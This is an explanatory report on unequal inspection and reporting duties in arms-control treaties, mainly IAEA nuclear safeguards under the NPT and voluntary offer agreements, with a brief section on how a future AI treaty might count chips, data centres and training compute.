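# Unequal inspection and reporting duties in treaties, and how an AI treaty could scale them

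## What does it mean for a treaty to check some states more than others?

Members of a treaty that restricts weapons or pollution need a way to learn whether the others are complying. Most such treaties require states to report on their own activities, and the stricter ones also provide for inspections. These duties are rarely equal. Japan must open all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities to international inspectors, while France, which runs more reactors, may choose which of its civilian sites to offer them. Governments have argued about such differences since the 1960s. The argument now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because states differ enormously in their capacity to build advanced AI systems. No treaty yet provides for AI inspections.

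### From declaration to conclusion

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations research institute UNIDIR and the London research centre VERTIC, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply with an agreement. Verification usually follows the same sequence, starting with the state being checked.

That state files a declaration, a formal report of what it holds or does. The first declaration sets a baseline, and later ones should follow from it. In the handbook's example, a treaty requires a party with 35,000 troops to cut them by 10 per cent a year, so its next declaration should give 31,500. Any other figure would need explaining. Inspectors also get their list of places to visit from the declarations.

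An inspectorate then compares the declaration with what is on the ground. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, founded by governments in 1957. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and its Statute also makes it responsible for safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspection meant to keep nuclear material out of weapons. According to the IAEA's overview of safeguards, inspectors at a nuclear plant compare the operator's records with the state's reports, verify the stock of material and take samples. They also fit seals and cameras, which keep a record between visits.

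*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) separates the correctness of a declaration from its completeness, because a declaration can be correct in every line and still omit an entire plant, which checking the declared items cannot reveal. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme until 1991 while the IAEA inspected mainly the sites that Iraq had declared. After the programme was discovered, the agency's governing board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Under it, they can usually enter a location at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already inspecting the same site, and they can take environmental samples in places the state never declared.

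An inspected state must do much more to show that its declaration is complete than to show that it is correct. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, the IAEA had to establish that the government had declared all of the weapons and all the material for them. Mayhew and colleagues write that the IAEA could do this because South Africa let inspectors go anywhere at any time, which allowed them to reconstruct the programme's history. Few governments have offered inspectors that much access.

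Finally, the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state every year and reports it to its member governments. According to an EU statement to the agency's board in June 2026, 75 states received the IAEA's strongest finding for 2025, the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Another 63 had accepted the same level of inspection but were still under evaluation. The agency could draw no conclusion about material that Iran had earlier declared at several facilities. A missing conclusion is not in itself a finding of guilt. Ukraine also went without the broader conclusion because conditions outside its control kept inspectors away from some declared material, but the agency saw nothing there that pointed to weapons work. Inspectors can report that something is wrong, or that they were unable to look, but they have no power to correct it, so governments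 decide what happens next.

### Reporting on oneself and being checked by others

Transparency is weaker than verification, but the two are easy to confuse because both begin with a state's report. UNIDIR and VERTIC use "transparency" to mean openness in general, with information that all parties can freely obtain. In treaty practice, it is useful to reserve the word for a state's reporting on itself and to call an outsider's check of that report verification.

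The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines relies heavily on reporting, with little inspection. Its members send yearly reports to the UN Secretary-General, who can organise a fact-finding mission if a serious doubt arises, but the treaty has no permanent corps of inspectors. Landmine Monitor, a network of non-governmental organisations, does much of the checking, and its researchers gather facts on every country, including those outside the treaty. The Paris Agreement on climate change also relies on reporting. Governments count their own emissions, and outside experts review the figures but have no right to enter power stations.

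Self-reporting costs little and is not intrusive, but it depends as much on the reporting government's competence as on its honesty. A ministry with few statisticians may report wrong numbers in good faith. A treaty can make reporting or inspection duties unequal by requiring longer reports from some states or inspecting them more often, and it can do one without the other.

### Why inspection has to be rationed

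Inspection intensity means how often, how deeply, for how long and at what notice inspectors may check a site or a state. These can vary separately. The IAEA may make some routine inspections without warning, but its inspectors may then go only to the points in a plant through which nuclear material should flow. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors permanently at missile factories to monitor what came out of the gate.

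No treaty sets every inspection and reporting duty at its maximum, partly because of cost and partly because of secrecy. Watching every chemical plant in the world continuously would be extremely expensive, as UNIDIR and VERTIC point out, and beyond a certain level more spending adds little certainty. Exchanging data on missile locations makes a treaty easier to verify, but Mayhew and colleagues observe that the same data would help an enemy target the missiles. Companies also have secrets to protect, and they lose working time to every inspection.

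Even partial inspection may deter a government from cheating, provided it minds being caught, because it cannot know where or when inspectors will come. UNIDIR and VERTIC judge a system by whether it has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to act. Which violations are significant depends partly on how many weapons the parties have agreed to keep. Mayhew and colleagues give the case of a state that hides a tenth of its warheads. The hidden warheads change little if the agreed total is 4,000 but matter much more if it is 100, and in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, one or two could be decisive. On this reasoning, inspection should become more intense as missing a violation becomes more dangerous.

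The parties to a treaty have limited money and goodwill, so they have to decide where to use them. They may sort states or facilities into tiers. Within each tier, all members have the same verification duties.

### Three grounds for unequal duties

Diplomats start from the principle that a treaty should treat all its parties equally. In 1978 the UN General Assembly called for verification methods that do not discriminate, and UNIDIR and VERTIC say the usual design rule is that whatever applies to one party applies to all. They add that treating low-risk states the same as others may waste effort but still be worthwhile if it gets the treaty signed. Treaties nevertheless depart from equal treatment based on a state's legal status, what a state or site holds, or a state's capacity to comply.

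The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT; text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs) assigns safeguards duties by legal status. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States meet that definition, and the treaty requires only its other members to accept safeguards.

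The treaty presents this as one side of a bargain. The non-nuclear-weapon states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to open their peaceful nuclear activities to IAEA inspection. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to help anyone else acquire them and to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Every member keeps the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Inspectors verify only the non-nuclear-weapon states' promise not to acquire weapons, and nobody is responsible for verifying that the five negotiate in good faith.

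The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons for every member, so it has no privileged group of possessors. Inspection varies by what a site holds, and a plant that makes an ingredient of nerve gas is subject to closer inspection than one that makes a common solvent. UNIDIR and VERTIC explain that negotiators knew no inspectorate could track every chemical with a possible use in weapons, so they listed the worrying ones in three groups, called schedules, and set a different level of checking for each. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), founded in 1997, does the checking. According to a 2024 OPCW paper reprinted in WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2026), it assesses declarations, inspects declared military and industrial sites, and investigates reports that someone has used chemical weapons. A member may also request a challenge inspection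 of another member that it suspects.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 adjusts reporting duties to a country's capacity. For example, a developing country whose statistical service cannot manage full reporting may report on fewer greenhouse gases than Germany must. The agreement calls this allowance "flexibility".

Whether a state can ever change its position matters a good deal. Under the NPT it cannot, because the cut-off date has passed, and a country that tested a bomb tomorrow could still join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. A chemical company can lower its own inspection and reporting load by changing what it makes. A state's capacity should grow with time, and the lighter reporting rules should end as it does. Legal status has always been defended as part of the NPT's bargain, and it is the hardest of the three grounds to defend as a response to risk, since the treaty does not oblige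 the states that certainly have nuclear weapons to accept inspection.

### Unequal burdens, unequal law

The same rule can burden two states very differently. Every non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. For a country with dozens of reactors and fuel plants, that means regular record-keeping, camera monitoring and visits, while a country with no nuclear material has almost nothing to show. The IAEA offers such countries a small quantities protocol, which, as the Arms Control Association explains, releases them from some of the ordinary obligations while they meet certain criteria. By the IAEA's count, 99 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had such a protocol in mid-2025.

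Averages are therefore of little use here. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's own totals for 2025, including nearly 3,000 in-field verifications in 191 states and more than 24,000 seal checks. The verifications average fewer than sixteen per state, but probably very few states had close to that number.

This is unequal treatment only in a loose sense, because the inspectorate allocates its effort by what states are capable of, not what they intend. UNIDIR and VERTIC acknowledge that the IAEA devotes enormous resources to states of which only a tiny minority might ever cheat, because anyone who owns dual-use technology (technology with both peaceful and military uses) could misuse it. A law-abiding country with a large nuclear industry is therefore inspected more because of the size of that industry.

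Conversely, states can carry the same burden under different legal obligations. All five nuclear-weapon states have signed voluntary offer agreements, under which they list civilian facilities and the IAEA chooses some of them to safeguard. Suppose it chooses a power reactor in one of the five and treats it exactly as it treats a reactor of the same design in a non-nuclear-weapon state. The two operators fill in the same forms and work under the same cameras. But the first government listed its reactor by choice, and it may withdraw material from safeguards on terms not available to the second. The IAEA's conclusions reflect this difference. For 2024, its finding for all five nuclear-weapon states together, as summarized by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), covered material at ten selected facilities and allowed for material that had left safeguards as the agreements permit.

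The two kinds of inequality call for different remedies. Shorter visits or outside funding can ease a heavy burden, but they don't help a government that objects to having a lower legal status than another. States may also object to who does the checking. At a workshop that Mayhew and colleagues describe, participants from non-nuclear-weapon states objected to arrangements in which nuclear powers inspect only each other, because everyone else must then take the result on trust.

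### What an AI treaty would watch

Proposals for an AI treaty mostly concern physical equipment, since software is easy to copy and hard to find. Advanced AI models need very large numbers of specialised chips. Companies install these chips in data centres, which are large buildings with heavy supplies of power and cooling. The chips are used for training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data. An inspectorate would try to count the chips, data centres and training runs.

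Two units appear repeatedly in this report. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of these steps used to train it. An H100-equivalent is a unit of hardware capacity equal to the computing capacity of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. A newer chip with twice the capacity counts as two H100-equivalents.

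An H100 can perform at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second of the kind that training uses. Ten thousand of them, running for 100 days at 40 per cent of that speed, would complete about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A count of H100-equivalents thus gives an upper limit on what a state could train in a given time. The same chips could instead run a finished model for its users, so to learn what the state did train, inspectors would need evidence of how it used them.

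## What must non-nuclear-weapon states accept that nuclear-weapon states need not?

Article III of the NPT requires every non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards on all "source or special fissionable material" in its peaceful nuclear activities. Source material is thorium and natural or depleted uranium, and special fissionable material is mainly enriched uranium and plutonium. The duty covers whatever the state controls, at home or abroad.

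Article III gives the nuclear-weapon states only one duty, which every other party shares. They may not export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material will be under safeguards there. An American company can therefore sell reactor fuel to South Korea only if the fuel will be under safeguards in South Korea, but Article III does not require safeguards at the company's American factory.

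A non-nuclear-weapon state has 18 months from the start of talks with the IAEA to bring its safeguards agreement into force. Some have taken decades. By the IAEA's count, three had not done so by mid-2025. Two of those, Guinea and Somalia, did so in 2026, according to *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) by the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna.

### What a comprehensive agreement requires

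All these comprehensive agreements follow one model, IAEA document INFCIRC/153. The agency's board approved it in 1971, and Finland brought the first such agreement into force a year later, according to Liou's *Legally bound*.

Most of a non-nuclear-weapon state's work is accounting for its nuclear material. The state sets up a national accounting system, usually under a regulator that collects figures from plant operators, and sends the IAEA an initial report of all its nuclear material. Inspectors verify the report, which becomes the opening balance. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) explains that states report certain exports and imports of uranium at an early stage of processing, but full accounting starts only once the uranium is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment.

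From then on, the operator records every receipt, shipment and loss, and the state reports the changes monthly. The operator also takes stock at intervals. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 180. It should hold 520. If the stocktake finds 517, the missing three kilograms are "material unaccounted for", and the IAEA has to judge whether ordinary measurement error explains them.

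The state must also give the IAEA design information for each plant, such as its layout and the route that material takes through it, so that the agency can decide where to measure and put cameras. Originally, states could wait until about six months before nuclear material arrived. Since 1992 the IAEA has asked for the information as soon as a government decides to build, under a rule called modified Code 3.1. Iran was not applying that rule in 2023, although the IAEA regards it as a legal obligation.

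INFCIRC/153 provides for three kinds of inspection. Inspectors use ad hoc inspections to check the initial report and, later, material that is about to leave the country or has just arrived. Routine inspections cover the plants in normal operation and give access only to the records and to agreed points in the flow of material. If the IAEA finds a state's information and explanations inadequate, it can request a special inspection to see more, including places outside the routine list. It has rarely used this power. When it asked North Korea for a special inspection in February 1993, the government refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the NPT.

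Even a state under a comprehensive agreement may object to individual inspectors. In 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced ones. The IAEA reported that the withdrawal directly and seriously affected its work, particularly at the enrichment plants.

The agreement also has a gap for submarines. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) points out that the NPT does not forbid non-explosive military uses of nuclear energy. INFCIRC/153 therefore lets a non-nuclear-weapon state remove material from ordinary safeguards to fuel a naval reactor, once it has made an arrangement with the IAEA. Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with British and American help, is negotiating such an arrangement, and Brazil is in talks over its own submarine.

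### What the Additional Protocol adds

Under a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA has the authority to check whether a state's declaration is complete, but limited tools for doing so. The 1997 Additional Protocol gives it more tools. A state with a protocol in force must report on many things that involve no nuclear material, including research on the nuclear fuel cycle, workshops that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, the purpose of every building on a nuclear site, and the government's nuclear plans for the next ten years. A centrifuge workshop should therefore appear in the state's reports well before any uranium reaches the plant that will use the parts.

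Inspectors can follow up these reports through "complementary access", the short-notice visits that the protocol allows. Liou notes that they may enter any building on a nuclear site. They may also wipe surfaces there for particles that would reveal undeclared enrichment. They may not use this access to check every declared location one by one. The state may shield commercial secrets, for example by covering a control panel, provided that the inspectors can still answer their question.

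No article of the NPT requires an Additional Protocol. The IAEA's member governments restated in 2025 that signing one is a sovereign decision, but that a protocol is binding once in force. Hiroshima Prefecture's yearly survey of nuclear disarmament and safeguards (2026) records that Brazil, Iran and Russia all insist that the decision is sovereign. Export conditions make that choice less free. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, agreed in 2011 that its members should sell the most sensitive technology only to states with a protocol or, for the time being, an approved regional arrangement. Japan and the United States require a protocol in their own nuclear cooperation agreements.

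A state that accepts the protocol can also end up with fewer inspections. Once the IAEA concludes that the state has no undeclared nuclear activity (the "broader conclusion"), it can check declared plants less often and less intensively, an arrangement called integrated safeguards. Nuclear-weapon states can't qualify for this reduction, but they have little need for it. JAEA's table for 2024 shows that 71 of the 75 states with the broader conclusion had integrated safeguards. Japan has received the broader conclusion every year since 2003, according to its Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026).

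### The offers of 1967

During the NPT negotiations, West Germany, Japan and Italy were building nuclear industries. They saw that under Article III, inspectors might interrupt their companies' production and learn industrial secrets, while American and British competitors worked undisturbed.

President Lyndon Johnson responded on 2 December 1967 by announcing that, once safeguards under the treaty took effect, the United States would let the IAEA apply them to all American nuclear activities except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer two days later. Neither offer covered weapons programmes. Both governments wanted to show that safeguards did no commercial harm and that they would accept the safeguards they were asking other countries to accept.

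The United States had already accepted safeguards voluntarily on a small scale. Carlson and colleagues report that the IAEA put its first safeguards system into practice in 1962 in Japan, Finland and the Congo, where safeguards came with the supply of nuclear material or technical help, and at four reactors that the United States had volunteered.

Turning both offers into working agreements took more than a decade. Britain's entered into force in 1978 and the American one in 1980. France's followed in 1981, the Soviet Union's in 1985 and China's in 1989. France and China had their agreements in force before they joined the NPT in 1992.

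### How a voluntary offer works

Many of the procedures in a voluntary offer agreement come from INFCIRC/153, but the state decides what they apply to. It can add facilities to its list or remove them.

The IAEA does not have to select any particular share of the listed facilities. At a plant it selects, the operator supplies design information, keeps accounts and receives inspectors much as a Japanese or German operator would. The American agreement also has a protocol that lets the IAEA request design information and accounting reports from other plants without inspecting them.

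Finally, a nuclear-weapon state may withdraw material from safeguards by moving it from a selected plant to an unsafeguarded one, including a military one, if it follows the notification procedure in its agreement. The IAEA therefore verifies less than it does in a non-nuclear-weapon state. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*, inspectors check that the safeguarded material stays in civilian use and that any withdrawal follows the agreement's terms.

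Adams (2017), in *Comparison of the Obligations Contained in Voluntary Offer Safeguards Agreements*, writes that few people understand how the duties of the five nuclear-weapon states differ. They differ most in how much each government offers for safeguards and in whether its Additional Protocol gives inspectors access.

| State | Agreement in force | What the state offers | Facilities under safeguards in 2024 | Complementary access |
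|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1989 | Facilities that it chooses to list | One power reactor, one enrichment plant | None |
| France | 1981 | Material and facilities that it designates | One fuel fabrication plant, one reprocessing plant, one enrichment plant | Limited |
| Russia | 1985 | Facilities that it chooses to list | One storage site | None |
| United Kingdom | 1978, with a new agreement from the end of 2020 | All civilian material, with exclusions for national security | One enrichment plant, two storage sites | Limited |
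| United States | 1980 | All civilian facilities, with exclusions for national security | One storage site | Similar to that in non-nuclear-weapon states |

Hiroshima Prefecture is the source for the information on facilities and the comparison of protocols. The United States, the first of the five nuclear-weapon states to host a complementary access visit, accepted nearly the whole model protocol but kept the right to exclude activities for national security reasons. Under their versions, China and Russia mainly supply information, much of it about nuclear trade and cooperation with non-nuclear-weapon states. This can help the IAEA find a secret programme in a third country, but not in Russia or China, where such a programme would not violate the NPT anyway.

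France is also inspected by Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which runs its own safeguards over civilian nuclear material in the European Union and is also a party to France's agreement with the IAEA. Euratom's inspectors have access to all French sites with civilian material, including the many that the IAEA has not selected. French operators are therefore used to international accounting and inspection in a way that Russian operators may not be.

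Britain had the same arrangement until it left Euratom. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now oversees civilian safeguards and prepares plants for the IAEA's visits. ONR says in its 2025 report that it enabled all the IAEA's inspections to go ahead, and that it was still helping the agency understand differences between the records at British sites and the country's accounting reports. Britain offers the IAEA no less than it did before, but Euratom's inspectors, who used to go everywhere, no longer visit.

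### Ten facilities

The table shows a total of ten facilities in five countries. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024) gives the same number and types for 2022, so the selection seems fairly stable. In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,150 verification activities in the field worldwide, at over 1,380 facilities and other locations. The ten facilities make up less than one per cent of those locations.

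A long list of eligible sites evidently does not lead to much inspection. The United States offers all its civilian facilities, including more than 90 power reactors, but in 2024 the IAEA had one American storage site under safeguards. In France, 17 facilities were open to regular IAEA inspection that year, and the agency inspected three: the reprocessing plant at La Hague, the Georges Besse enrichment plant and the plant at Marcoule that makes fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides. Hiroshima Prefecture puts the French inspections at ten visits and 61 person-days. Citing the British regulator's report for 2024, it also gives a figure of 37 IAEA inspections in the United Kingdom. The IAEA does not publish the number of inspections in each nuclear-weapon state.

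The IAEA selects so few plants mainly because it has to pay for inspectors and has more pressing uses for them. It must apply safeguards to all the material under a comprehensive agreement, but it doesn't have to select any plant from a voluntary list. When it does select one, the reasons are usually practical. Working at an advanced plant in a nuclear-weapon state can teach inspectors how to safeguard a similar plant elsewhere. Inspection at the source can also save effort later, and Liou gives the example of shipments to non-nuclear-weapon states. If inspectors measure and seal a container of fuel before it leaves France, their colleagues in the receiving country can check the seal instead of measuring the fuel again.

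The mix of facilities fits this explanation. Eight of the ten enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or store nuclear material, and only one is a power reactor. Britain's two storage sites matter because the country holds the world's largest stock of civilian plutonium, about 140 tonnes. If the IAEA had wanted to spread the burden evenly among electricity companies, it would have chosen far more reactors.

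### What the yearly conclusions cover

What the IAEA's annual conclusion about a state covers depends partly on the state's agreements. Only a state with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol can receive the broader conclusion, which covers *all* of its nuclear material. If the state has no protocol, or the IAEA has not finished evaluating whether it has undeclared material, the conclusion covers only *declared* material. In the IAEA's view, it cannot give credible assurance that a state has no undeclared nuclear activity without the protocol's measures.

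For the five nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA's conclusion covers only the selected facilities. In its statement for 2022, the IAEA said that nobody had withdrawn material from the selected facilities in France, Russia or the United Kingdom. It did not say this about China or the United States, where withdrawals would have been lawful.

The two systems therefore have very different rules for when inspectors lose sight of declared material. When the IAEA could not verify Iran's declared stock of highly enriched uranium in 2025, the EU called this a matter of compliance with Iran's safeguards agreement. A nuclear-weapon state could give notice, move the same kind of material out of a selected plant, and still comply with its agreement.

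The IAEA draws no safeguards conclusion for some states, most of which have very little nuclear industry. According to JAEA's table, it drew none in 2024 for 15 states that still had an outdated small quantities protocol, which suspended most inspection and reporting duties, or for the three that then had no comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA based its conclusion for the United States on one storage site.

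### India, Israel and Pakistan

India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, form another tier. Under their item-specific agreements, the IAEA applies safeguards only to the material, facilities and equipment that each agreement names.

Before the NPT, all safeguards applied only to the specific items supplied, so a buyer could have an inspected reactor in one town and an uninspected one in the next. In the 1950s, some exporters of reactors and uranium sent their own inspectors to check that buyers used them peacefully, and the IAEA gradually took over the job. The rules it later adopted for item-specific safeguards, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), let the agency take over an arrangement only if that arrangement essentially matched its own principles and procedures.

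Hiroshima Prefecture lists 16 facilities under safeguards in India, ten in Pakistan and one, a research reactor, in Israel. India has more facilities under IAEA safeguards than the five nuclear-weapon states together, although the NPT does not require it to accept any. India has designated its civilian facilities for safeguards, but it decided which ones were civilian and left out the prototype fast-breeder reactor at Kalpakkam, which could substantially increase its plutonium production. India also has an Additional Protocol, which is much like those of China and Russia and does not provide for complementary access.

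An item-specific agreement is stricter than a comprehensive one for the items it covers. The IAEA states that nobody may use these items for *any* military purpose, which would rule out a submarine reactor. But the IAEA cannot draw conclusions about facilities outside the agreement. In Israel, these include the Dimona reactor, which outside analysts regard as the source of plutonium for the country's undeclared weapons.

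### Is it worth inspecting a weapon state's civilian plants?

One argument against inspecting civilian nuclear material in the nuclear-weapon states is that it wastes effort. Safeguards are meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons, but these five states already have weapons, and the NPT does not stop them from making more material in military plants that no inspector visits. They have little reason to secretly divert plutonium from their own civilian stores, especially when their safeguards agreements let them take it openly. Inspecting them takes time away from inspections in countries where a diversion would mean a new nuclear-armed state.

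Covering all of the roughly 150 power reactors in the United States and France would add about 340 verification activities a year to the IAEA's workload, an increase of about 11 per cent. This crude estimate assumes that each reactor would need the 2024 average for places the IAEA visited, which was a little over two activities. It leaves out the large fuel plants, which need far more work than a reactor. Still, it suggests that the IAEA could cover many more reactors in these two countries if governments paid for it. Governments have not thought the result worth the money, and they are probably right if detection is the only benefit considered.

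Sealing shipments at their origin saves work, and so does letting inspectors learn to inspect a new type of plant before a non-nuclear-weapon state builds one. Neither benefit depends on catching anyone. The inspections could also help verify a future treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons, which governments have discussed for decades without starting negotiations. Verification would require inspectors at enrichment and reprocessing plants in the nuclear-weapon states, and the IAEA already works at four such plants under the voluntary offers.

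Other governments could also learn something new from inspections where a civilian plant might plausibly serve a weapons programme. China is building two fast-breeder reactors at Xiapu, officially for civilian use. Hiroshima Prefecture reports that the US Department of Defense expects them to restore China's ability to produce weapons-grade plutonium. Regular accounting there would address a real uncertainty, unlike accounting at an ordinary American power station. But China would first have to put the reactors on its list, and for other governments to rely on the results for long, it would also have to give up the right to withdraw the reactors' plutonium. The value of inspecting a nuclear-weapon state's civilian plants depends heavily on the withdrawal clause.

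Johnson made his offer to reassure other governments that their companies would not carry the burden alone. It exposed American companies to possible inspection, which helped somewhat while governments were deciding whether to sign the NPT, but the burden has remained far from equal. Non-aligned governments still ask the five nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards, and some allies of the United States have also asked for wider coverage. A fixed minimum, such as requiring inspectors to cover one in every ten eligible plants, would have addressed the commercial complaint more directly than a list of plants from which the IAEA may choose to inspect almost none.

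## How does the IAEA turn an amount of material into an amount of inspection?

Under a comprehensive agreement the IAEA must account for all of a state's declared material, but it cannot weigh every drum and fuel rod. It needs rules for how often inspectors should visit a plant and how much they should check. These rules start from estimates of how much material a bomb takes and how quickly a government could make one from it.

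### One bomb's worth

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*, last revised in 2022, defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make one explosive device. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium, but for uranium it depends on enrichment, the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 per cent, and highly enriched uranium contains at least 20 per cent.

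The IAEA counts only the uranium-235 in enriched uranium. A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent or 125 kilograms enriched to 20 per cent. Below 20 per cent, the figure rises to 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because a state would have to enrich the material further before using it in a bomb and would lose some of the uranium-235 in the waste. For natural uranium, the IAEA uses a round figure of ten tonnes, which contain roughly 70 kilograms of uranium-235.

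The figures allow for the material a state would unavoidably lose in processing and machining, so they are not the same as critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn its material into finished metal parts for a bomb. Plutonium that is already metal needs little more than shaping. Plutonium in spent reactor fuel takes longer because a state must first separate it chemically from intensely radioactive waste. Low-enriched uranium also takes longer because a state must first enrich it further. The IAEA used these estimates to derive its timeliness goals, which are its target times for detecting the diversion of a significant quantity.

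| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Separated uranium-233 | 8 kg | As for plutonium | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for plutonium | One month |
| Plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
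| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | One year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals in the last column come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary, which allows longer goals for states with the broader conclusion. The one-month goal was still in use in 2026. That February, the IAEA (2026) reported to its board that it had reminded Iran of the goal at the end of July 2025, some weeks after the military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, and had told the government that its highly enriched uranium was already overdue for verification. Nearly a year later, inspectors had still not seen the material. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) gives the amount as 440 kilograms. At 60 per cent enrichment, the level Iran had reached before the attacks, that is more than ten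 significant quantities.

The IAEA estimates conversion times on the pessimistic assumption that the state already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed the process with dummy parts, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. Even so, its timeliness goals can be too long. A government that had made all these preparations and took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the parts in ten days, almost three weeks before inspectors discovered the loss. Monthly inspections would probably catch a less prepared government in time.

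The 20 per cent boundary also separates materials that are almost the same. For uranium enriched to 19.9 per cent, a significant quantity is three times as large as for uranium enriched to 20 per cent, and the timeliness goal is a year instead of a month. A plant that enriches uranium to just under 20 per cent therefore gets much lighter treatment, even though most of the work of reaching weapons grade is already done at that level. Any rule that sorts a continuous quantity into bands has this problem at its boundaries.

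### How many containers to open

The IAEA uses timeliness goals to decide how often inspectors visit a plant. It uses the significant quantity to calculate the sample size, which is how many items they check there.

Suppose a store holds 100 containers, each with one kilogram of plutonium. A government that wants a significant quantity has to empty at least eight of them. Inspectors choose containers at random and measure what is inside, and they want a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the eight. If they check a quarter of the containers, they have a three-in-four chance of missing any one empty container. Their chance of missing all eight is roughly 0.75 to the power of eight, or about 10 per cent, so they need to check about a quarter of the containers.

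The glossary's formula generalises this reasoning:

n = N(1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>)

Here n is the number of items to check, N the number in the store, d the number a state would have to empty, and β the highest chance the IAEA will accept of missing every emptied item. With N = 100, d = 8 and β = 0.1, the formula gives 25.01, which the IAEA rounds up to 26. The formula is a close approximation, and an exact calculation shows that 25 are enough.

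The IAEA commonly aims for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 per cent. For this store, inspectors would have to check 3, 9 or 26 containers respectively, so raising the probability from 50 to 90 per cent nearly triples the work.

A government trying harder to avoid detection could take half the plutonium from each of 16 containers, or a tenth from each of 80, instead of emptying eight. Inspectors would then be more likely to pick a container that had been tampered with. By the formula, 14 checks are enough if 16 containers were tampered with, and three are enough if 80 were. But inspectors would also need better instruments, because a quick radiation reading that exposes an empty container may miss one that is 90 per cent full. They therefore make crude checks on many of the items they sample and precise measurements on a few.

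Inspectors must choose containers at random, because a government that knew which 26 they would open could take plutonium from the others. A government that knew the inspection date could borrow plutonium from another plant to replace what it had taken. To prevent borrowing, the IAEA sometimes inspects several plants in a country at once. At fuel factories it can instead arrive at short notice on a randomly chosen day, after the operator has committed itself to up-to-date figures by filing them electronically.

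Loose material is harder to check than containers. In a plant that dissolves spent fuel and separates the plutonium, inspectors must compare measured inputs with measured outputs, and every measurement has some error. If a plant processed 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the uncertainty in its yearly balance were 1 per cent, that uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. A state could hide the loss of one bomb's worth within that error without falsifying any record, and the probability of detection would be low, according to the glossary. The IAEA also has to keep the false alarm rate low, usually around 1 per cent, so it cannot treat every small shortfall as a theft. It uses cameras, seals and observation of the process to partly make up for the uncertainty in the accounts.

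### Are the significant quantities too large?

Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in 1995 that the IAEA had set its significant quantities far too high. The plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki used about 6 kilograms, less than a significant quantity. Cochran and Paine calculated that a state could make a smaller but still devastating explosion, equal to a thousand tonnes of TNT, with about 3 kilograms in a simple design and as little as one kilogram in an advanced one. They wanted the IAEA to cut the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their existing values.

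Defenders of the existing values reply that a government building its first bomb would not start with an advanced design and would waste material while learning. They therefore consider 8 kilograms a reasonable planning figure for what such a government would have to divert.

The sampling formula supplies another defence, because inspectors may still detect thefts smaller than the significant quantity. In the store of 100 containers, inspectors who check 26 in order to detect the loss of eight would still have about a 70 per cent chance of detecting the loss of four and a 26 per cent chance of detecting the loss of one. If the IAEA lowered the significant quantity to one kilogram and kept its 90 per cent target, inspectors would have to open 90 containers instead of 26.

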